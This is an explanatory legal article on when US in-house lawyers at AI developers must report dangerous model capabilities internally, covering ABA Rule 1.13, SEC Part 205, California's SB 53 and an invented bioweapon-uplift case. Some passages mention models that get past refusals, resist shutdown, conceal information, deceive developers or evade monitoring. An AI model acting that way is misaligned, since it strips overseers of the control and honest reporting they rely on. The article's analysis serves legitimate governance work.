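# When in-house lawyers at AI developers must report dangerous model capabilities internally

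## The client, the lawyers and the chain of reporting

In-house lawyers are employees who provide legal services to their company. At an AI developer, they may learn that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning it can do something that could cause severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In the United States, professional-conduct rules, securities rules and corporate law then affect whether the lawyer must report up, which means taking the matter to senior officers or the board of directors. Separate rules govern reporting out, which means disclosing client information to someone outside the company.

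The two most important texts are the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* and Part 205 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. *Rule 1.13* is a model rule on lawyers for organisations, which the states have adopted with variations. Part 205 sets conduct rules for lawyers who practise before the SEC, the federal regulator of securities markets, on behalf of certain companies. Neither text mentions AI, so any conclusion about a dangerous model is an inference from general wording.

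### What in-house counsel do, and for whom

Legal work at an AI developer is divided much as it is at other technology companies. Product counsel work with the team that builds and releases a particular product, and review launches, user terms and marketing claims. Employment counsel handle contracts, dismissals and staff complaints, which can include a researcher's complaint that a model is unsafe. Litigation counsel defend lawsuits and run internal investigations. Securities counsel check what the company tells investors, and policy counsel deal with regulators and legislators. The chief legal officer, often called the general counsel, is the most senior lawyer. Stevens (2025) notes in *ABA Formal Opinion 514* that lawyers for organisations advise on everything from contracts to potential criminal liability, and give this advice to the individuals likely to act on it.

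Under Rule 1.13(a), the lawyer represents the organisation, not those individuals. The organisation acts through its "constituents", who are its officers, directors, employees and shareholders. The SEC (2012) applies the same principle in Part 205, under which advising and working with executives does not make them the lawyer's clients. The American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed the issue again in January 2025, in Formal Opinion 514. According to the ABA Journal's *What are ethical obligations for an organization's counsel when giving legal advice*, the committee urged lawyers to explain their role to constituents "early and often", because people who talk to a company's lawyer tend to assume that the lawyer is theirs. If a head of product asks whether a risky launch could make him personally liable, counsel has to make clear that she acts for the company and that he may need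 his own lawyer.

An executive therefore cannot keep a reportable matter from the board simply by telling the lawyer to drop it. But in Nebraska, one of the states that have adopted the rule, the comment in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.13. Organization as client* says that lawyers must ordinarily accept the decisions constituents make for the organisation, "including ones entailing serious risk". The duty to act starts when the lawyer knows of a violation that is likely to injure the organisation substantially. Even without such a violation, the comment permits a lawyer to go to the highest authority with any matter she reasonably believes is important enough. So a lawyer who reads an alarming test result may well be allowed to tell the board but not required to.

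That highest authority is ordinarily the board, though the law can place it elsewhere, for example in a company's independent directors. Counsel at a developer with a nonprofit parent or another unusual structure would have to check who holds it.

### Evaluations, safety frameworks and release decisions

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a given capability. For biological weapons, evaluators may compare a model's long answers with those of experts, or run an "uplift trial", which measures how much access to the model helps novices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explains that a model that refuses harmful requests in testing may still have the underlying capability, and a user may later find a prompt that gets past the refusal. Evaluators therefore try to draw out everything the model can do by testing versions that rarely refuse, adding software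 tools, or training the model further on the task. OpenAI regards any single round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. The summary a lawyer reads is an estimate that may overstate or understate the model's capabilities.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards. METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a release. These counts reflect the policies at that time. Companies revise them, and Anthropic has since replaced the version METR used.

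A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background in the field) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Typical safeguards include training the model to refuse, automatically monitoring its output, limiting early access to trusted users, and protecting the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) from theft.

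Companies differ on who decides whether to release a model and under what conditions. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after an internal governance body approves the safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards are good enough. Amazon has committed not to deploy a model over its threshold until the model has appropriate safeguards.

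Product counsel usually receive a launch file with an evaluation summary, a description of the safeguards and a launch date. They should read the framework's wording as closely as the test result. At OpenAI, a chief executive who overrules the advisers may still be acting within the company's policy, but the same decision at Amazon could contradict a published commitment. This difference can have legal consequences in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

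### The invented case

Suppose a developer has built a model but not yet released it. An evaluation suggests the model gives novices substantial help towards building a biological weapon. The company's published safety framework bars releasing such a model without certain safeguards. The safeguards are late, but the company has not changed the release date.

The product team's lawyer reads all of this in the launch file. The head of product, who set the date, knows it too, but nobody has told the board. The model has harmed no one because nobody outside the company can use it yet.

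These facts are alarming, but they are not enough to determine whether anyone is breaking the law. It is unclear whether Part 205 covers the company, how reliable the evaluation is, and whether the head of product means to go ahead without the safeguards or expects them to be ready in time. The answer to any of these questions could change what the lawyer must do.

### Confidentiality, privilege and reports inside the company

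Counsel might hesitate to pass the evaluation on, since lawyers must keep their clients' secrets. Two different protections are involved here.

A lawyer's ethical duty of confidentiality covers all information relating to the representation, whatever its source, and applies both in and out of court. The comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* distinguishes this duty from attorney-client privilege, which applies in judicial and other proceedings where someone tries to compel evidence about the client. According to *§ 38.02 Professional Responsibility Distinguished*, privilege is also limited to communications, while the ethical rule extends to everything the lawyer learns through the representation.

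The leading decision on privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, made payments to foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other officers and employees. The tax authorities then demanded the answers. The court of appeals limited the privilege to communications from people senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that test, reasoning that middle- and lower-level employees often have the information that counsel need.

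At an AI developer, those employees would include the people who run the evaluations. If counsel ask an evaluator what the biology result means in order to advise the company on the launch, privilege probably covers the answer. It probably does not cover the evaluation report if scientists wrote it to choose safeguards and only later sent counsel a copy. Counsel must treat both the answer and the report as confidential.

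Reporting up breaches neither confidentiality nor privilege, because the lawyer is telling the client about the client's own affairs. The SEC states in Part 205 that a lawyer who takes such information to the issuer's officers or directors does not reveal client confidences or privileged information. State rules imply the same conclusion. The comment to Rule 1.6 gives lawyers implied authority to make disclosures that are appropriate in carrying out the representation, and Rule 1.13(b) directs the lawyer to refer the matter to higher authority in the organisation. Complying with Rule 1.13(b) should therefore not breach Rule 1.6.

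Even inside the company, the comment to Rule 1.13 allows a lawyer to disclose information to constituents only with the organisation's express or implied authority, or where the confidentiality rule otherwise permits it. The lawyer should also limit the risk that the information reaches outsiders. A memorandum to the chief legal officer easily meets these conditions, but a post about the bioweapon result in a chat channel open to all staff probably does not.

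A lack of privilege also does not excuse a lawyer from reporting. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), the release that accompanied Part 205, notes that a lawyer and an issuer can have an attorney-client relationship for the purposes of the rule even where privilege would not protect their communications.

### Where the duties come from

State conduct rules apply to the most lawyers. The American Bar Association only proposes a model, and each state adopts its own version and disciplines lawyers under it. Nebraska adopted paragraph (b) of the model's Rule 1.13 word for word, but its comment describes referral to higher authority as "often" necessary, while the version from the Washington Courts uses "ordinarily". The Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* include referral in a list of measures, alongside advising the company to get a separate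 legal opinion. Counsel in the invented case would have to start with the text in force where they are licensed.

Part 205 is a set of federal rules that Congress ordered in section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It took effect on 5 August 2003. It covers lawyers who practise before the SEC for an issuer, which in broad terms is a company with registered securities, a duty to file reports, or a registration statement on file and not withdrawn. The rules are a minimum, so states may demand more of their lawyers, but Part 205 prevails where a state standard conflicts with it. The SEC received 167 timely comment letters on its proposal, and much of the argument was over which lawyers to cover and how much evidence should trigger a report.

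Officers' fiduciary duties come from corporate law, mainly that of the state where the company incorporated. Every officer, lawyer or not, owes the company care and loyalty. These duties matter most for the chief legal officer, who is usually an officer of the company as well as its lawyer, and much less for a junior member of the product team. They also matter indirectly, because a lawyer may have to report another officer's breach. Part 205 defines a breach to include "nonfeasance" (failing to do what duty requires) and "abdication of duty", so an officer can commit one by doing nothing.

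Company policy can add further duties. A code of conduct may require every employee to report safety concerns, and the safety framework may set up a channel for them. Microsoft's framework, for example, provides for channels through which employees, customers and outsiders can report concerns about how a model performs, including serious incidents. Breaking such a policy is mainly a matter between the employee and the employer, but it also has some weight in professional ethics, because the comment to Rule 1.13 lists the organisation's policies among the factors a lawyer should consider in deciding how to proceed. An internal channel does not remove a duty under Rule 1.13 or Part 205, so a lawyer who has filled in a form on the company's safety portal may still have to go to the chief legal officer.

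### The elements of the two reporting duties

The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.13 Organization as Client* breaks the trigger in Rule 1.13(b) into six numbered elements. The table regroups them and sets them beside the corresponding provisions of Part 205.

| Element | Rule 1.13(b) | Part 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | A lawyer for an organisation | A lawyer who appears and practises before the SEC in the representation of an issuer |
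| Awareness | Knows | Becomes aware of evidence |
| Evidence | No separate element | Credible evidence on which it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely |
| Actor | An officer, employee or other person associated with the organisation | The issuer, or any of its officers, directors, employees or agents |
| Link to the lawyer's work | The matter relates to the representation | No separate element beyond practice before the SEC for the issuer |
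| Violation | Of a legal obligation to the organisation, or of law that reasonably might be imputed to it | A material violation of US securities law, a material breach of fiduciary duty, or a similar material violation of US federal or state law |
| Timing | Under way or intended | Past, ongoing or about to occur |
| Harm | Likely substantial injury to the organisation | No separate element |
| First step | Act in the organisation's best interest, and refer the matter upward unless the lawyer reasonably believes that this is unnecessary | Report at once to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive |

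The State Bar of Arizona applies its list to an example in which an in-house employment lawyer notices that the chief executive's assistant regularly takes coffee and tea home from the break room, and the chief executive tells the lawyer to ignore it. The State Bar doubts that the assistant is violating an obligation to the company, given the chief executive's apparent consent, or that a few missing supplies would cause substantial injury. If they would not, the rule does not require the lawyer to report to the board. A chief financial officer who embezzled from the company, however, would clearly be violating a legal obligation to it.

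## Which lawyers and companies each rule covers

Rule 1.13 applies to any lawyer who represents an organisation, whether that is a listed company, a private start-up or a charity. Counsel to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owe the foundation the same duty that Microsoft's counsel owe Microsoft. The rule binds lawyers through their licences, so a lawyer licensed in Nebraska who takes a job at a developer in San Francisco is still subject to discipline in Nebraska, and may be subject to it in California as well.

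Part 205 covers fewer lawyers because the company must be an issuer and the lawyer must be "appearing and practicing" before the SEC on its behalf. Many lawyers at AI developers probably don't meet the second condition, even where their employer clearly meets the first.

### Which developers are issuers

A company is an issuer, even if it is not listed, when it has a registration statement on file with the SEC, which is the document a company files before it sells securities to the public. The SEC estimated that about 11,484 issuers are subject to Part 205 and planned no changes to the rule, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Renews Lawyer Violation Reporting Mandate*, a summary of a 2025 Federal Register notice.

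Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are issuers because they list their shares on US exchanges, which requires registering them. SpaceX became an issuer in 2026, and its shares began trading on 12 June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. It owns the developer xAI, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*.

Anthropic became an issuer under Part 205 when it filed its registration statement with the SEC on 26 October 2026. It had sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* notes that the statement had not yet taken effect, so Anthropic could not sell any shares, but the filing was enough for Part 205. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that trading began on 19 November, and since then Anthropic has been an issuer in the same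 way as Microsoft.

Anthropic's legal form and ownership do not affect whether it is an issuer, which depends on what the company has registered or filed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The definition of an issuer has no exception for either.

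OpenAI is harder to classify because its status depends on whether a confidential draft counts as a filed registration statement. The company took its first step toward an IPO in June, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* describes that step as a confidential draft, announced on 8 June, with a public filing still to come. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, has since ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while concern about AI safety is so high.

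Submitting a draft registration statement probably does not count as filing one. A company that submits a draft gets the SEC staff's comments in private before it has to publish anything. The SEC opened this procedure to all companies in 2017 and widened it in March 2025, according to Goodwin's *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025). SEC staff state in *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) that submitting a draft "is not a filing of a registration statement", so the company owes no filing fee yet and nobody has to sign the draft. Submitting a draft also does not lift the ban on offering securities before filing. A company going public has to file openly at least 15 days before its road show, the round of presentations to investors.

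Those answers concern fees, signatures and offers. They do not mention Part 205, and they are the views of staff, which the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved. But the wording of Part 205 supports the same conclusion. In describing lawyers' work, the SEC refers to documents "filed with or submitted to" the Commission, while its definition of an issuer refers only to a company that "files or has filed" a registration statement. The difference suggests that a submission alone does not make a company an issuer. However, the SEC wrote the definition in 2003, fourteen years before it opened confidential review to every company, and may never have considered the question. No source cited here settles it. On the better reading, OpenAI is not an issuer unless it has registered securities for some other reason, such as having too many shareholders to remain unregistered.

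The lawyers preparing OpenAI's draft registration statement may correspond with SEC staff every week and still fall outside Part 205, because their client is not yet an issuer. The rule will start to apply to them on the day OpenAI files publicly. A lawyer who learned of a violation months earlier could argue that Part 205's duty doesn't cover her, because it falls on a lawyer who "becomes aware" of evidence and she did so before the rule applied. She would be unwise to rely on that argument, since she would still have the evidence while representing an issuer. If OpenAI withdrew the statement before it took effect, the company would no longer be an issuer on the basis of that filing.

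### What counts as appearing and practising

The phrase suggests a lawyer standing up at a hearing, but most of the work it covers happens at a desk. Part 205 lists four activities:

1. Transacting any business with the SEC, including communications in any form. An email to SEC staff about a prospectus is enough.
2. Representing an issuer in an SEC administrative proceeding, or in connection with an SEC investigation, inquiry, information request or subpoena.
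3. Advising on US securities law or SEC rules about a document that the lawyer has notice will be filed with or submitted to the SEC, or that will become part of such a document.
4. Advising an issuer whether US securities law or SEC rules require it to file or submit particular information.

The fourth activity includes advice that the company can leave something out. If securities counsel at a listed developer advises that an evaluation result does not belong in the annual report, she has appeared and practised before the SEC, even if she never contacts it.

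In 2002, the American Bar Association objected that the SEC's first draft of this definition would cover people with only a minor part in a filing, such as a non-specialist who reviewed a few pages. It proposed covering only lawyers with significant responsibility for securities compliance, or with overall responsibility for advice on legal compliance and governance. A group of 77 law firms warned that lawyers might limit their involvement in a matter to stay outside the rule. Fifty academics, by contrast, feared that if the SEC covered only the lawyers who signed filings, companies would keep signatures to a minimum and nobody would have to report.

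The SEC did not adopt the bar association's test, so its rule covers a junior lawyer who does any of the four things. It did add a notice requirement, so a lawyer who drafts a contract without knowing that it will go to the SEC does not appear and practise before the SEC merely because the company later attaches the contract to a filing. At an AI developer, for example, the rule does not cover a commercial lawyer merely for negotiating a cloud-computing agreement without knowing that securities counsel will file it a year later.

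Once a covered lawyer has reported evidence of a material violation, anyone the company directs to investigate it as a lawyer also counts as appearing and practising before the SEC. That could include a litigator or product lawyer who has never read a securities filing.

This applies only to lawyers who provide legal services to the issuer within an attorney-client relationship, so having a law degree or a licence is not enough. The bar association had argued that lawyers who move into other jobs and keep their licences, as often happens, should owe the company no more than colleagues who are not lawyers. The SEC accepted much of this argument and gave the example of licensed lawyers at broker-dealers who deal with the Commission but provide no legal services.

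A lawyer's job title does not determine whether they are covered. A lawyer who works outside the legal department can be covered, and a lawyer can have an attorney-client relationship with the company without a formal agreement. The SEC treats whether that relationship exists as a question of federal law, which generally depends on what the lawyer and the company expected and understood. State ethics law is relevant but does not control the answer.

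### Four lawyers at a listed developer

Consider four people at a developer that, like Anthropic, has listed its shares. Each holds a US licence.

The first lawyer drafts risk factors, the part of a prospectus or annual report that warns investors what could go wrong. This can be a large job at an AI developer. Business Today counted about 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's prospectus, including warnings that models might resist shutdown or conceal information. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* describes another risk, that AI-assisted research could push capabilities ahead of the company's safety measures. A lawyer who advises on the wording of such a warning is giving securities advice about a document she knows the company will file, so Part 205 covers her. If she came across the biology evaluation in the invented case while drafting, she would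 have to consider it under both Part 205 and Rule 1.13.

It may be less clear whether her colleagues are covered. Suppose she asks the product team's lawyer for two paragraphs on how the company tests its models. Read strictly, the third activity requires advice on securities law, and a product lawyer who supplies facts gives none. But the SEC's 2003 release, in discussing subsidiaries, gives preparing part of a disclosure document as an example of appearing and practising, and does not say that the preparer must also give securities advice. A product lawyer who writes text for a filing should therefore assume that she is covered, though one who answers a factual question over the phone has a better argument that she is not.

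The second lawyer reviews the safety report that the developer publishes with a new model. She checks whether it describes the evaluations fairly and whether it contradicts the company's safety framework. If the report goes only on the company's website, her review is not one of the four activities, even if investors read the report closely. Her work does qualify if she knows that securities counsel will incorporate the report into a filing and she advises on what securities law requires it to contain, or if someone asks her whether the company must disclose the results to the SEC and she gives a legal answer. The product team's lawyer in the invented case, who has only read the launch file, is in the same position as this reviewer. She is probably outside Part 205 at a listed developer, and Part 205 does not apply to her at OpenAI while the company is not an issuer. Rule 1.13 applies to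 her at both.

The third lawyer handles employment disputes. She might defend the company against an evaluator who claims that his manager dismissed him for objecting to a launch. Defending that claim in an employment tribunal or state court is not practice before the SEC. If the evaluator also complains to the SEC and it sends the company a request for information, the lawyer who handles the response is practicing before the SEC, because she is representing an issuer in connection with an SEC inquiry. The SEC's rule would also cover the employment lawyer if a securities lawyer had reported the evaluator's allegations as evidence of a material violation and the chief legal officer then assigned her to investigate them. An ordinary internal investigation, opened because the evaluator complained to human resources, would not bring her under the rule. Rule 1.13 covers her in all these situations,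 provided the matter relates to her representation of the company.

The last of the four works as a policy manager. She qualified as a lawyer and still pays her bar dues, but in her job she meets legislators and writes position papers on AI regulation. Even if she discusses disclosure rules with SEC staff, she does not appear and practise before the SEC for these purposes so long as she provides no legal services to the company. Rule 1.13 should not require her to report up either, because she does not represent the company as its lawyer. She still has the duties that come with any law licence, such as not engaging in fraud.

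The policy manager's position becomes uncertain if colleagues start to use her as a lawyer. If the head of policy asks whether a new state law applies to an unreleased model, and the manager replies with a memo marked as legal advice, she would have a lawyer's duties under Rule 1.13 in that matter. Part 205 would also apply if her advice fell within the four activities that rule covers. A company that wants to keep policy staff outside both rules should send legal questions to the legal department, and the policy manager should decline to answer them.

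### Subsidiaries and Google DeepMind

Some of the largest AI developers are not publicly listed themselves. Google DeepMind, for example, is owned by Alphabet, which is listed. If Part 205 covered only the listed company's own lawyers, a parent could move sensitive legal work to a subsidiary, whose lawyers would have no duty to report under the rule.

The SEC closed that gap by defining "issuer" to include anyone the issuer controls, if the lawyer provides legal services to that subsidiary on the parent's behalf, at its request or for its benefit. This definition applies when deciding whether a lawyer appears and practises on an issuer's behalf. The 2003 release gives three situations in which it would apply. The lawyer may have an explicit or implicit arrangement to represent the whole group. The parent may assign her part of a document it will submit to the SEC. Or she may be working at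 the parent's direction when she discovers misconduct material to the parent.

An American lawyer at Google DeepMind is covered if Alphabet asks her to draft the passage on advanced AI for its annual report. She is probably not covered if she negotiates a lease for a DeepMind laboratory, because the lease has nothing to do with the SEC, even though it indirectly benefits Alphabet. A safety review is harder to classify. If Alphabet's legal department directs her to check whether DeepMind followed its framework before releasing a model, and she finds that managers hid a test result, her situation fits the third example in the SEC's release. But the text of the rule extends only the meaning of "issuer" and leaves the four activities unchanged, so she could object that a safety review is not practice before the SEC. The text is binding and supports her objection, but the SEC's release shows how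 the agency understood that text when it adopted it, and she would take a real risk by ignoring the release.

If the SEC's rule covers a DeepMind lawyer, reporting to DeepMind's own senior lawyer may not be enough. The SEC expects a subsidiary's lawyer to report evidence that is material to the parent company up through the parent, which here means to Alphabet's chief legal officer. Under Rule 1.13, where she reports depends first on which company she represents. If her client is DeepMind alone, the report would naturally end with DeepMind's own highest authority.

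Lawyers at xAI are in a similar position in relation to SpaceX. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, according to SmartAsset, but the OpenAI Foundation kept control. Microsoft's status as an issuer therefore probably does not extend Part 205 to OpenAI's legal department.

### Lawyers outside the United States

Part 205 defines an attorney as anyone qualified to practise law in any jurisdiction, "domestic or foreign", so a solicitor in London or an avocat in Paris meets the definition. The SEC originally proposed treating foreign lawyers exactly like American ones, and received more than 40 comment letters on the international aspects of the proposal. Many commenters asked for a complete exemption. Foreign lawyers argued that they might not be competent to recognise a violation of US law, and most commenters warned that a proposed duty to withdraw and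 notify the SEC would conflict with foreign lawyers' obligations at home.

The SEC responded by excluding the "non-appearing foreign attorney". A lawyer has to meet three conditions to qualify:

- She is admitted to practise outside the United States.
- She does not hold herself out as practising US law, and does not give advice on it except in consultation with US counsel.
- Any work she does that would otherwise count as appearing and practising is either incidental to her ordinary practice abroad or done in consultation with a lawyer admitted in the United States.

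In an example the SEC gives, Part 205 covers a Canadian lawyer who independently advises an issuer on how SEC regulations apply to a periodic filing. The lawyer could have remained outside the rule by working on the filing with US counsel and not holding himself out as practising US law. The SEC presents this kind of consultation as a way for foreign lawyers to avoid the rule. It also excuses lawyers practising abroad from complying where foreign law prohibits it.

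Two lawyers in the same London office can therefore have different duties. Suppose Alphabet asks Google DeepMind for a passage on dangerous capabilities to include in a document for the SEC, and an English solicitor drafts it with Alphabet's securities counsel in California. Although she is working for the parent's benefit, the foreign-attorney exclusion exempts her from Part 205. An American colleague doing the same work is covered. So is a lawyer qualified in both England and New York who presents herself as a US lawyer, because she fails the exclusion's second condition.

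The Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors in England and Wales, including those who work in-house. An English solicitor must look to its rules to decide whether to take a concern to senior management. Rule 1.13 binds her only if she also holds a US licence or comes under a US state's authority by practising there.

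## Dangerous capability and legal violation

Rule 1.13(b) and Part 205 both require lawyers to report violations. A dangerous capability is not necessarily a violation, because no federal statute generally prohibits companies from building or releasing a model that has one. The lawyer who reads the biology result in the hypothetical case therefore has to identify a law, or a duty owed to the company, that someone is breaking or intends to break.

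### The argument that every dangerous capability is reportable

A lawyer might reason that anything this dangerous must go to the board. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An evaluation shows that a model has a dangerous capability.
2. The company plans to release the model, or to use it widely inside the company.
3. Doing so would break the law, or a duty that someone owes the company.
4. The violation would probably cause the company substantial injury.
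5. A lawyer who knows of such a violation in a matter related to her work must report it up.

In the hypothetical case, the evaluation and the launch date support the first two steps, and the last step restates Rule 1.13(b). The claim that release would break the law must rest on a legal rule, however great the danger. Selling a highly toxic pesticide is dangerous, but it is legal if the company has a licence and follows the rules on labelling and storage. The comment to Rule 1.13 also ordinarily leaves risky business decisions to managers.

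Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, may not supply a rule for every severe danger, although someone defending the argument could claim that it does. Negligence requires careless conduct and normally an injury, but an unreleased model has probably injured nobody, and a company that restricts access to it may be acting with care. Public nuisance, a claim over interference with rights the whole public shares, is a better candidate because a court can order a defendant to stop before anyone is hurt. California is now using that theory against OpenAI. If it succeeds, lawyers will find violations in more cases of risky testing, though the state would still have to show that OpenAI did something wrong beyond having a capable model.

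The American Bar Association's model rule refers to "a violation of a legal obligation to the organization", while the District of Columbia's rule omits "to the organization". Read literally, the District's rule would cover a manager who breaks a legal duty owed only to customers or the public, even if the law would not impute the breach to the company. The District's own comment includes the missing words, so the difference is probably small in practice. Under either wording, the obligation must be a legal one, so a lawyer's belief that releasing the model would be immoral is not enough.

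### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the law most likely to supply the missing rule. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) shows that an August 2025 draft defined "dangerous capability". Legislators then merged that definition into the definition of "catastrophic risk", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

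The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
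- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, so the biology result in the invented case may not qualify. An evaluation can show that novices did better with the model's help without showing that the help was expert-level or unavailable in a textbook.

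SB 53 does not make a model illegal, even if the model poses a catastrophic risk. The Act regulates how developers plan for that risk and what they tell the public and the state about it. It applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones, who together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

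SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, which makes the promises in those frameworks legal obligations. If a framework bars releasing a model without certain safeguards, releasing it without them violates the law. The framework must also cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, so a developer could break its own rules before releasing the model to customers.

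The company can avoid a violation by changing the framework first. SB 53 does not forbid it to weaken its safeguards, but requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Counsel would have to check who has the power to make the change, because a head of product who decides alone that the biology rule no longer applies has probably not amended the framework.

The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may redact details for reasons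 such as public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Leaving out the biology assessment altogether would break this duty, even if every safeguard was in place.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The biology result isn't such an incident because nobody has come to harm. The only category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

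A large developer that breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Legislators reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly committee. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that misleads the public about catastrophic risk violates the Act but does not face this fine. A breach is still a violation whether or not a penalty of that size could injure a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

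### Other states and federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, describe it as similar to SB 53, but with a more detailed framework and a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days for reporting an incident. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), it also requires a transparency report at or before deployment and bans materially false or misleading statements in what developers send the regulator. Rule 1.13(b) covers intended violations as well as actual ones, so a lawyer who learns in December 2026 of a plan to launch in January without the required report may already have something to refer upward, even though the Act is not yet in effect.

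Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor signed in 2026, requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic AI risk. A manager who removes a report about the biology result from a summary could put the company in breach of that law. A lawyer whose employer does business in Illinois should also check the current text and status of that state's SB 315.

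Congress could override, or pre-empt, all of these state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but as of early December 2026, no federal statute does so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation impliedly pre-empts conflicting state laws.

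Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. A court could still strike down a state law, but a lawyer can't treat SB 53 as void just because an executive order criticises laws like it.

The bill closest to changing this is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026. Its original text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the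 change. Industry wants a uniform national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of a technology trade group warned at a December panel that conflicting state rules burden smaller companies most.

If Congress pre-empted SB 53, breaking a published framework might no longer be a violation in itself. But the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable law in place, so a false promise to follow the framework could still be fraud.

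### European law and Part 205

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to take safety measures, including evaluating the model, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to Kodama and Chen, the Act binds any frontier developer that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office gives it a waiver.

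OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Meta has not, and must show compliance by other means. Breaking the Code is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, of a violation of the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A European duty may not yet apply to the unreleased model in the hypothetical case, but it probably would if the company launched the model in France next month.

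Rule 1.13(b) covers a "violation of law" that reasonably might be imputed to the organisation, without specifying a jurisdiction. An American lawyer who knows that her company is about to release a model in the EU in breach of the EU AI Act should therefore treat this as a violation under the rule. Part 205 is narrower because its definition of a material violation mentions only US federal and state law, so a breach of the Act does not qualify on its own. It could still lead to a material violation, for example if the company tells investors that it complies with European law when its executives know that it doesn't.

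To be reportable under Part 205, a breach of a US law such as SB 53 must also be "similar" to a securities violation or a breach of fiduciary duty, and Part 205 does not define "similar". A misleading public statement about catastrophic risk resembles securities fraud, so there is a good argument that a breach of SB 53's ban on such statements qualifies. It is less clear that releasing a model without the promised safeguards is similar to either. A cautious lawyer at a listed developer would report such a release anyway, especially since the same facts may involve a breach of fiduciary duty.

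### What the company tells investors

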